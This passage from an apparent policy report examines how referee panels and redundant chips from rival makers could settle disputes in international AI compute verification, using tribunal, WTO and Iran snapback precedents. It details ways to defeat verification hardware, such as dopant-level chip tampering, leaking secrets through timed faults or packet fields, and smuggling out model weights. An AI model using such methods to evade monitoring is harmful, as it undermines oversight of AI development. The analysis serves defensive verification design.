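In the worked example of a dispute, the correct entry of the matrix was 43, but the prover's record contained 44. Suppose the inputs are secret, so only the referees can redo the multiplication. There are three referees, and they must be unanimous to rule either way. Two are honest and vote to condemn the prover. The third belongs to an ally of the prover and votes to clear it, so the panel deadlocks.

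If the claim stands by default, the prover's declaration still officially counts as true and the prover keeps its model. The ally needed only one vote to achieve this, whereas a false ruling would have taken three.

If the claim fails by default, the prover is in breach whatever its ally does. But suppose the prover is honest, its record contains 43, and an ally of the challenger holds the third seat. The ally votes to condemn, the panel deadlocks, and the honest prover is in breach. A broken network link that silences one honest referee would have the same result.

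Under the third default, the panel makes no finding and inspectors look for more evidence, for instance by re-running other parts of the training. They may catch a dishonest prover, but perhaps too late. If the inspection takes 90 days and the run has 60 days left, the prover can finish the model and copy it before the inspectors report. The agreement could order the run to pause, but the challenger's ally could then stop an honest run for 90 days with a single vote. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, idling 100,000 chips for that long would waste about $430 million.

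| Default in a deadlock | Dishonest prover, one seat held by its ally | Honest prover, one seat held by the challenger's ally |
|---|---|---|
| The claim stands | Escapes | Keeps its model |
| The claim fails | Is in breach | Is in breach |
| Inspection while the run continues | Gains time | Has to open its records |
| Inspection while the run pauses | Loses time and may be caught | Loses time and has to open its records |

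Negotiators could try to choose between the first two defaults by weighing the possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the prover in a deadlocked case broke the rules, A the harm from clearing a guilty prover, and B the harm from condemning an honest one. Condemning does less harm on average if pA > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(A + B). If clearing a guilty prover is four times as harmful as condemning an honest one, the prover's claim should fail whenever p is above 20%.

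But p depends on the default, and either default is wrong in most of the deadlocks it decides. False votes carry some risk of exposure, so an ally of either party will cast one only if it changes the outcome. When the claim stands by default, the prover's allies have a reason to block rulings against guilty provers, but the challenger's allies gain nothing by blocking rulings in favour of honest ones. Most deadlocks then involve guilty provers, whom the default clears. When the claim fails by default, the incentives are reversed, and most deadlocks involve honest provers, whom the default condemns.

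This argument assumes that honest referees always agree, as they should when the arithmetic is exact. On questions of judgement, some deadlocks come from honest doubt, and a fixed default will be right in some of those cases. For the one-step check, though, I think the argument is a strong reason to gather more evidence when the referees deadlock.

### Six ways out, and who gains power from each

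The rules could require fewer votes to clear a prover than to condemn it, for example two to clear and four to condemn on a panel of five. If all five referees vote, they always reach a ruling, because fewer than four votes to condemn means at least two to clear. But the outcome is then the same as under a simpler rule that lets the claim stand unless four referees vote to condemn, so any two referees can protect a guilty prover. The two rules differ only if a referee doesn't vote. With three votes to condemn, one to clear and one referee silent, the simpler rule would let the claim stand, while the two-threshold rule would leave the dispute undecided.

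A deadline prevents a case from continuing indefinitely, but it gives delay the same effect as a vote for the default. If the claim stands unless the panel rules within 30 days, the prover's ally can keep requesting documents until day 31 without having to sign a false output. Whoever can grant extensions also gains power over the result.

The agreement can provide for substitutes when referees don't turn up, although this doesn't help when a referee is present and dissents. If each state names its own substitute, the panel is as partisan as before, but no state can stall it by keeping its referee away. If an outside official names the substitutes, that official can change the balance of the panel. Whoever decides that a referee is absent could also use this power to remove an opponent whose connection failed for an hour.

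Giving a neutral chair the tie-breaking vote makes the chair the single referee whenever the others deadlock. The panel could instead choose a tie-breaker by lot after a deadlock, but this gives a losing party a reason to force a deadlock. If a third of the candidates would side with that party, doing so turns a certain loss into a one-in-three chance of winning.

When exact calculations disagree, repeating the check on new machines can rule out a random fault. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one that found on the order of one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found on the order of thirty. Even at the higher rate, a one-minute check has about a one in two billion chance of such an error. If the referees still disagree after the second check, the likely explanations are a wrong setting, a flaw in the design or a lie. Whoever supplies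 the new machines gains power, because machines with the same planted flaw will repeat the wrong answer.

The agreement should also specify how the second result counts. Suppose a losing party can demand repeats until one favours it. If each repeat has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, three repeats give the party a 27% chance of getting a wrong result in its favour. A repeat should therefore add to the earlier results instead of replacing them.

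The last remedy is for the prover to disclose a little more at each stage. Baker and colleagues list steps an inspecting party could take after an ambiguous finding. It would start by asking for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control, and then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely. If that doesn't settle the matter, the prover's own employees could look at its records directly, and eventually the inspectors could too. In extreme cases, the prover would have to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

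In a dispute over a matrix multiplication, the first disclosure can be small, because each entry of the product depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns and use two bytes per number, that row and column take up about 16 kilobytes, while the full matrices together take up 67 megabytes. The rules could require a dissenting referee to name an entry and state the value it got, and the panel would then disclose only the row and column for that entry. For this to work, the prover must already have committed to each row and column separately.

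This lets any referee force some disclosure by dissenting. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal algorithms or small amounts of training data. A referee working for the challenger could also dissent repeatedly, and 4,096 well-chosen disputes would reveal both matrices completely. The agreement could limit the number of disclosures per run, or suspend a referee whose stated value turns out to be wrong.

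Baker and colleagues also suggest applying only part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, when the evidence is unclear. This is supposed to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. But on a split panel, it would let the challenger's allies impose part of a penalty on an honest prover just by blocking its acquittal.

### AI chip rules that expire

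Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work through a related deadlock, in which states can't agree on new rules. They assume that every large AI chip contains an extra processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can check and restrict what the chip does. Its software contains the rules that states have agreed on. The basic version of their scheme works as follows:

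- A few major states or groups of states are approvers, and every change to the rules needs all of their signatures.
- Each set of rules expires, for example after three months. A chip whose rules have expired locks until its owner installs new ones.
- If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

The signatures protect each approver from rules that target it. The expiry date forces owners to install stricter rules once the approvers have agreed on them. But without the option to extend that date, one approver could threaten to let every chip in the world lock unless it got what it wanted. This threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way to bypass the locks on its own chips.

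The number of approvers needed to extend the rules creates a further problem. If one is enough, an approver could sign stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three must sign, any two can refuse and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which rules they run, although an owner could claim that some chips were lost in transit and use them elsewhere. They also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and blocks conflicting ones, but they leave the details to further research.

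Replacing the approvers with a supermajority vote would remove the vetoes, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject it. Other members could pass rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, unless that state alone held the n − q + 1 votes that block a change. (Aarne and Petrie give a figure that is one vote too low.)

A fallback ruleset could also apply when the current rules expire. It might let small clusters compute anything and larger ones run models that approvers have already judged safe. Losing a vote would then matter less, but such a fallback would be hard to build into early versions, and major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everybody and should need the consent of all the major states. Expiry might then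 stop only the chips used for research.

Their companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), proposes a more flexible approach to approval, in which different kinds of update could need different approvers and an update could change how later updates are approved. A dispute panel could copy the first idea easily. The second is riskier, because a group that wins one vote could use it to change the voting rules in its favour.

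A prover in a deadlocked case could receive a provisional clearance that expires after three months unless a majority of the panel renews it. Suppose the panel has five seats, condemning takes four votes, and the prover has two allies. The allies can block a conviction, but they need a third vote to renew the clearance. This makes a deadlock less useful to a guilty prover. It also means that three referees can stop a training run by refusing to renew, even though condemning officially takes four. Negotiators may be happy with that, but they should know they are agreeing to it. They can reduce the harm to an honest prover by letting it keep running models already in use while the disputed training is on hold.

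The pressure to compromise carries over less well. When rules expire, every state's chips lock, including those of the state that blocked the change (unless it has found a way around the locks). But when a provisional clearance expires, only the prover suffers, so the challenger's allies have no reason to renew it. States can also agree on a rule halfway between two proposals, while a referee deciding which of two numbers is correct can't choose the midpoint.

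The argument for vetoes is also much weaker in disputes than in rule-making. A state can reasonably ask for a veto over new rules that will bind it. But if it can also veto findings that it broke existing rules, it can ignore those rules whenever it likes.

### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in The Hague in 1981, as part of the agreement that ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. Each state appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three from other countries. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses for them. This prevents either state from keeping the neutral seats empty. It also makes the appointing authority very powerful, since the neutral members usually decide contested cases.

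Most cases went to chambers of three, with one member from each group and the third-country member as chair. An award required two votes, so if the two national members disagreed about how much Iran owed, the chair had to persuade one of them to join. In *Economy Forms Corporation v. Iran* (1983), the American member, Howard Holtzmann, thought the award was too low but joined it anyway, explaining that something was better than nothing. The rules of the International Chamber of Commerce avoid this bargaining by letting the president of a tribunal decide alone when there is no majority.

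Bargaining over the value of a seized company can give a fair result, because the true value is often uncertain. Bargaining over a calculation would be much more harmful. If a chair needed a partisan colleague to agree on whether the answer was 43 or 44, the colleague could demand a concession on something else, such as a lighter penalty.

The two-vote threshold protected the tribunal against boycotts, because when an Iranian member refused to sign an award, the other two members of the chamber could still issue it. Absences were harder to handle when relations broke down. In September 1984, two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård, and the tribunal's work stopped for months until Iran replaced them. The tribunal also required members who resigned to finish the cases they had already heard, so a resignation couldn't force a case to start again.

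Despite all this, the tribunal resolved nearly 4,000 claims and awarded American claimants more than two billion dollars. The payment arrangements probably mattered as much as the voting rules. The 1981 agreement put one billion dollars of frozen Iranian assets into an account at a Dutch bank. Successful American claimants received their money from that account, so Iran couldn't escape an award by refusing to pay. An AI agreement would need something similarly valuable that a third party could hold, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

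### The WTO's empty appeals court

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because world trade rules required every member government to agree before a panel's report took effect. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this default, so a report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. That almost never happens, so the losing government can't block a report on its own.

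However, it can appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case, and every WTO government must agree to each appointment. From 2017, the United States blocked all new appointments. It complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, missed its 90-day deadline for rulings and allowed members whose terms had expired to finish their cases. By December 2019, only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal.

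The panel's report can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it by appealing to a body that has no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did it in January 2023 after losing cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

The WTO took away the loser's veto over rulings, but any member could still veto appointments, and that was enough to stop the rulings. A treaty panel can avoid this weakness if its rules keep each referee in office until a successor arrives and dismiss any appeal that nobody hears in time. Such rules favor the existing referees and whoever won the first round, so states would want to examine the initial appointments carefully.

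In 2020, the European Union, China and other World Trade Organization members created their own appeals arrangement, based on arbitration. It works only between governments that have joined, and the United States has not. A group of states could similarly continue an AI panel without a member that blocks it, but the group couldn't make that member open its records.

### Snapback and the Iran nuclear deal

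Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council wrote that relief into Resolution 2231. A resolution to restore the sanctions would normally need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked it. Resolution 2231 therefore included a "snapback" clause. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* describes it as a way to restore the sanctions without giving any Council member a veto.

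Under the clause, once a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. RFE/RL (2025) notes that the resolution needed at least nine votes and no veto. Any one of Britain, France or the United States could therefore have restored the sanctions, and Russia and China could not have stopped it.

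France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got only four votes, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

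The clause worked as designed in the narrow sense, but it gave a great deal of power to the states that could trigger it. The British ambassador told the Council that triggering it required only a notification from a party that believed there had been serious non-compliance. No referee had to confirm that belief first. If an AI agreement copied this, a challenger could accuse a prover and win unless the panel voted to clear the prover. The challenger would need only enough allies to block that vote, whatever the disputed calculation showed.

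The losing side disputed the trigger. Mishra reports that Russia argued the three European states had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken its terms by imposing their own sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records that Russia and China also pointed to the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that they now add that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions for good. Britain and its allies maintain that the sanctions still bind every UN member.

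States had already argued over who may trigger the clause in August 2020, when the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to treat it as a party. An AI agreement could avoid some of these arguments by making the trigger something anyone can check, such as two signed records with different hashes for the same step. States could still argue about whether the challenger had standing or had completed the earlier stages, so the agreement would have to specify who decides.

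Russia and China couldn't veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the bodies that monitor them. A Council committee oversees the sanctions with support from a panel of experts. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that members have to agree on the experts by consensus, and that the Council failed to do so for a year. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China rejected eight candidates the UN Secretariat put forward in April 2026. The committee also had no chair and didn't meet once in the year after its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

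The experts' mandate also had an expiry date, and renewing it took an ordinary resolution. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the mandate for another year, but Russia and China vetoed it. The 2015 deal had made the sanctions return by default, but the monitoring still ended by default, so the two states that had lost the first vote could stop the monitoring with a veto.

Two votes that no state could veto passed, but neither restored the expert panel. In March 2026, Russia and China objected to the Council holding a meeting on the sanctions. The meeting went ahead after a vote of eleven to two, with two abstentions, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where no state has a veto, voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the Council.

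The United States now wants to set up a monitoring panel outside the Council, as The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* mentions a possible team that includes the United States, Britain, France and Germany. It would be modeled on the group formed after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea sanctions in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but all four states already support the sanctions, so Russia and China have little reason to accept its findings. If an AI panel lost its seats in the same way, a prover could also refuse to show its secret inputs to a replacement team it had never agreed to.

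## Can chips from rival makers do the checking?

To accept a chip as referee, both sides would have to trust its maker, even though the chip itself, unlike a state or an institute, has no interests to protect. If an American chip returns 44 for the disputed entry, Beijing will suspect that somebody designed it to do so, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip. Neither government can easily prove that its chip hasn't been rigged. Several recent proposals therefore let each side use its own device and accept a result only if the devices agree. This should work for a single matrix multiplication, but nobody has yet built such a system for AI, and the approach usually lets any one device block a ruling.

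### Why it is hard to clear a chip

A large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and many companies help design and make it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the points where someone could tamper with a chip and concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. An attacker could hide a flaw in circuitry that the designer licensed from another company, or swap a piece of silicon when the chip goes into its package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) adds that the owner can't patch such flaws later.

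Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who tampered with a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour. The altered chip has no extra parts and the same layout, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

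Accidental flaws get through factory tests too. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) mentions smart cards whose faulty random number generators let researchers break 184 keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens.

Inspectors could take apart a random sample of devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one in a thousand. If an attacker has altered 1,000 devices, a sample of that size has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But an attacker who wants to influence a dispute needs to alter only the few devices that will act as referees. With three altered devices, the chance falls to 0.3%.

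Choosing each referee device at random from a large stock makes it harder to plant an altered one. To have a 50% chance of getting an altered device into a given referee position, an attacker would have to alter half the stock, and inspectors who took apart ten devices at random would almost certainly find one, provided they could recognise the alteration. Random selection doesn't help against a flaw in the design, because every device would have the flaw and none would look unusual.

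Attestation doesn't solve the problem either. A signature shows which device produced a result, but not that the device works as its maker claims. Researchers have also recently defeated attestation from more than one maker.

### Comparing two devices

Suppose the United States and China each supply a device. Both devices receive the same two matrices, check them against the prover's commitments and multiply them. If both return the same result, each government can accept it because its own device produced it, without having to trust the other's chip. A false ruling would require both devices to return the same wrong result, even though their makers want opposite outcomes.

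If one device returns 44 and the other returns a different number, there is no ruling. Because both must agree, either device can block a ruling, as on a two-member panel that must be unanimous. Comparing the results protects against false rulings by producing a deadlock instead. Both devices must also add and round in the same agreed order, since even uncompromised chips otherwise return slightly different numbers.

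The checking devices can be far simpler than the chips that trained the model. The prover and the challenger can identify one entry of the output on which they differ, so the devices only need to compute that entry. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which a cheap microcontroller can do in under a second. A state could therefore use an old, simple chip from a factory it controls, even if it can't make advanced AI chips.

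### A processor from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees rely on an extra processor that enforces the rules on each AI chip. If two rival blocs can't agree on a design for this processor, each could build its own to a common specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the pair as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

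Aarne and Petrie expect redundancy to be affordable. In their example, it raises the cost of security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

The blocs would still share the mechanism that compares the outputs. If someone alters it to always report a match, the second processor adds no protection. Comparing two 32-byte hashes takes only a few hundred logic gates, so the mechanism could be simple enough for both blocs to inspect. It would then need protection from later tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose putting it in a secure enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc.

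They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, because the builder has a strong reason to make them hard to open. They reject this for the processors, because a bloc could plant a flaw in them that restricts its rival's chips.

Petrie and Aarne discuss using three processors from different makers, which could detect a disagreement and vote on what to do. They would also like the processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. That ability makes the processor much more complex, and so harder to inspect, than a device that only settles a narrowed dispute.

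The design exists only in outline. Aarne and Petrie leave open how the two processors would work together on one device. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype of the wider scheme, but it uses measurements of a chip's power consumption.

### A sealed room with three computers

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to avoid sharing any digital component. The 2026 system overview, a working draft that invites corrections, describes monitoring devices that record hashes of the traffic in and out of the prover's AI servers. The other side later picks some of these hashes, and the prover has to bring the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre.

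The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one of them, the challenger trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They use different hardware, software and suppliers. A check has five steps:

1. The challenger sends in its request over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the data, and a splitter gives every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the recorded hashes and re-runs the computation.
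4. The clusters compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. The result goes to the prover and the challenger at the same time.

The splitter has no electronics, only glass fibres fused together so that light entering one of them divides among several. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or install a replacement and take the original to a laboratory. The one-way link has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The prover also monitors the link for light travelling in the wrong direction.

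The challenger's cluster has had access to the prover's secrets, so the prover must know exactly what the cluster sends out. A splitter copies the outgoing message to the prover, who compares it with its own calculation. The cluster could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover's equipment reads the message and sends it on as fresh pulses, with timing set by the prover. But the prover could then change the message, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent message to the challenger's cluster, which compares it with the original.

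Re-running a large computation requires fast chips, which are too complex to trust. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a small trusted device. The device gives the fast chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, then compares that output with the chip's. This prevents a compromised chip from simply copying the claim.

The chip could still calculate a false answer from the inputs. For example, a planted rule might add 1 to the last entry whenever the first row contains a certain pattern. The prover can follow the same rule when making its claim and choose training data to try to get the pattern into the inputs. In a narrowed dispute, the small device can prevent this by recalculating the contested entry itself.

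The full proposal is meant to identify every computation that a data centre runs, which is much more than a referee needs. It is also easier to apply to finished models than to training, where far more data moves between chips. The sealed room would be enough for a refereed dispute, and only a few matrices would have to enter it.

All clusters must agree, so the third party's cluster can't decide a case alone, as it could under majority rule when the two rivals disagree. But any cluster can block a result. Cankaya also leaves practical problems open, such as how to install and power the clusters securely, and which device should produce the signal that the splitter copies. Both sides would need guards, cameras and inspectors, so each would still have to trust people.

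### Records of network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to the hashes. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world and hash the contents of all traffic. The challenger would receive only the hashes, and a splitter would send the same hashes to the prover. The prover could recompute them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the device was sending out nothing else. The hashes could help a referee, because a prover that later invented training records would have to make them fit hashes it couldn't change.

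The prover could also smuggle results out in parts of a message that it is free to choose, such as the port number of a connection. The gateway would overwrite these parts with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so both sides would contribute to each number through a commit-and-reveal method. Both would then use splitters to check that the gateway inserted the right numbers.

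Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their traffic-cleaning device in Python at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre is about 2,500 times faster. They point out that others have built similar devices for such links, but their own design still needs testing in hardware.

The gateway also can't remove information hidden in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if a check tolerates small numerical differences, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

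### Myst and its 120 chips

Mavroudis and colleagues built a working device, Myst, from chips they did not trust. It is a circuit board with 120 tamper-resistant smart card chips that generate keys and decrypt and sign messages. The chips work in groups, and each chip holds only a share of its group's secret key. The team tested groups of two to ten chips, and also ran 40 groups of three at once.

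If a group has k chips, each from a different factory, its probability of being secure is

Pr[secure] = 1 − Pr[error]^k

where Pr[error] is the probability that any one chip is compromised or defective. With an error probability of 1% and three chips, the group is secure with probability 99.9999%. A single honest chip is enough, because the others can't reconstruct the key without its share.

This protection adds very little time to decrypting and signing. Decrypting took about 119 milliseconds and signing about 517, and using a group instead of one chip added less than 1%. Creating a key took noticeably longer with a group, because the chips have to exchange messages. Each extra chip added about 90 milliseconds, so a group of ten took nearly twice as long as a single chip.

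Signing suits this approach because the underlying arithmetic splits into sums. Suppose the key is 12 and three chips hold the shares 3, 4 and 5. To multiply the key by 7, each chip multiplies its own share by 7, and the results 21, 28 and 35 add up to 84, so no chip needs to know the key. Real keys are enormous, and the multiplication is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can check the finished signature with the public key, so if a chip contributes a wrong part, the false signature will fail the check.

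An AI operation such as matrix multiplication is much harder to divide. When both matrices are secret, the product includes terms that combine one chip's share with another's, which neither chip can calculate alone, so dividing the work takes more elaborate cryptography. If each chip repeats the whole calculation instead, it sees all the inputs and could leak them. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices also takes about 69 billion multiplications, far more than a smart card can do in a reasonable time.

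Even for signing, if every share is needed, one malicious chip can stop its group by withholding its share. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a chip that stops working is easier to find and replace than one that secretly leaks information. A treaty panel might find a rival's chip harder to replace.

### What exists so far

Cankaya points to several existing systems built on related principles. TRIS and CIVET analyse radiation from nuclear warheads and show inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. TrustGuard uses a small trusted device to recheck an untrusted processor's arithmetic before any result leaves the system. Its prototype has only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. Mavroudis and colleagues cite the Boeing 777's flight computer, which repeats each calculation on three processors and takes the majority result.

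| System | How it uses redundancy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Processors from two blocs on each AI chip | Both outputs must match | Outline only |
| Cankaya's sealed room | Three clusters must agree | Specified, with open questions |
| Secure Gateway Device | Both sides check the same hashes | Specified and partly simulated |
| TrustGuard | One trusted device rechecks an untrusted one | Prototype |
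| Myst | Each chip holds a share of a key | Working device with 120 chips |
| Boeing 777 flight computer | Majority of three processors | In service |

The systems now in use do not face the same threat. An airliner's three processors protect against breakdowns, and no rival state supplies one to influence the vote.

### When devices share a flaw

Myst's formula multiplies the error probabilities of the chips, which is correct only if their errors are independent. In that case, three chips that are each wrong 1% of the time are all wrong at once in one case in a million. But if a tenth of each chip's errors come from a flaw they all share, all three fail together in about one case in a thousand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

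| Devices | All wrong at once if errors are independent | All wrong at once with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

Two devices are still much better than one, but adding more is almost useless unless the added devices lack the shared flaw. The table also understates the difference, because comparing the devices' results catches nearly all independent errors but can miss a shared flaw that gives every device the same wrong number.

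*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At the time, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking the majority answer. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written independently from the same specification, and ran each on one million test cases. According to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

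*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that programs written by separate teams were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one programming problem in the experiment, so treaty negotiators can't use it to estimate how often their chips would fail together. The result does show that they shouldn't simply multiply the chips' failure rates to get that estimate.

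*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in writing several versions of a program has revived because language models make them cheap to produce. A panel could have a model write the checking software for each device. But if every state used the same model, or models trained on largely the same code, the versions might well share mistakes.

Referee devices are also prone to sharing flaws because their results must match to the last bit, and the easiest way to achieve this is to run the same mathematical library on all of them. An error in that library would then affect every device. It would be safer for the parties to agree on a written specification of the order of additions and the rounding, and for each side to write its own software from it. Differences between the programs' results on test inputs would then expose mistakes before any real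 dispute. These tests would not reveal an error in the specification itself, because every device that followed it correctly would reproduce the error.

A planted flaw is more dangerous than the 0.1% in the example suggests, because an attacker can choose when it takes effect. A state that has found a way to corrupt every device on the panel can save it for the case that matters most. Cankaya warns that attackers could rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment. They would still have to defeat all the devices at once, in the same way and without leaving evidence. This is harder when the devices have different designs, factories and software than when they are three copies of one design, since a single method could then defeat all three.

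### Fault or cheating?

When two devices disagree, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which one or why. Cankaya gives a cosmic ray and a software error as possible innocent causes. If states can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, cheating carries little risk. Even an excuse that others accept nine times out of ten cuts the expected penalty by 90%. But if states treat every mismatch as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

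The panel can identify the faulty device by the same method that narrowed the original dispute. Inside the sealed room, the devices compare their running totals and find the first addition on which they differ. In the small example, both devices calculate 3 × 5 = 15 and 4 × 7 = 28, but one adds these to get 44 instead of 43. Anyone can check that sum by hand, and publishing it reveals two numbers instead of two matrices.

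This shows which device was wrong, but not whether anyone caused the error on purpose. Repeating the check on a new device can rule out a random fault, but an error that recurs may still be an honest mistake.

A record of past errors is more informative. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how often innocent mismatches occur and what causes them. Suppose tests show one fault in every 10,000 checks, and a device then fails in two of its first twenty real disputes. Random faults at the tested rate would produce that result about once in 500,000 trials. Someone may have planted a flaw, or real disputes may put the device under conditions that the tests missed. The next step is to repeat the tests with inputs more like the real ones.

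### Leaks and forced shutdowns

A device can also leak information through a deliberate fault. Suppose the challenger's cluster in the sealed room contains a hidden rule to return a wrong result if the training data includes a certain military document. If the document is there, the clusters disagree and no result leaves the room. The challenger infers from the missing result that the data probably included the document. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per deliberate fault, and suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

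The limit has to be lower than that count suggests, because the timing of a fault also carries information. If the room runs 1,000 checks a year and the agreement tolerates one fault, the device can fail on any one of the checks or on none, which gives it 1,001 possible messages, or about ten bits. With ten tolerated faults, it could send about 78 bits. That is far less than a model's weights, but enough to answer several yes-or-no questions about secret data. Erasing the devices' memory after every check would help, because a device could then reveal only one bit about the data in each check.

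The prover can use faults in the same way to get information out of its data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. A prover could send about one kilobit a day past the gateway by faking failures at that rate and choosing where each one interrupts a model's answer. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at that speed would take millions of years.

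Shutdowns are a bigger danger. If every AI chip contains a processor from each bloc and locks when their outputs differ, either bloc can lock its rival's chips by making its own processor return a wrong output. The trigger could be a coded message or a date. Petrie and Aarne warn that using processors from several makers may increase the risk of such sabotage. The attacking bloc could protect its own data centres by secretly fitting them with unsabotaged processors, and could blame the shutdown on a software error.

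If a chip needs approval from only two of its three processors to keep running, one flawed processor can't lock it. But two compromised processors can then approve a forbidden computation, which a rule requiring all three to agree would prevent.

A referee can avoid most of this danger because it doesn't need to control the prover's chips. In Cankaya's sealed room, a mismatch only stops the result from leaving and starts an investigation, while the rest of the data centre keeps working. A saboteur could still deadlock a case, but would need another way to stop a training run. The gateway is harder to make safe because all traffic passes through it. If it closes whenever its parts give different results, one faulty part can cut off the data centre, but if it stays open, the prover could send out unrecorded data.

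## What can threshold cryptography add?

When rival chips each repeat a disputed calculation, every chip has access to the inputs. Threshold cryptography splits a secret among several holders so that a set number must cooperate to use it. A panel of referees could split the key it uses to sign rulings, or the disputed weights and data, so that a few captured referees couldn't forge a ruling or read the data. But the panel would still have to choose between protection against captured referees and protection against absent ones.

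### Sharing a secret

Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping the remainder.

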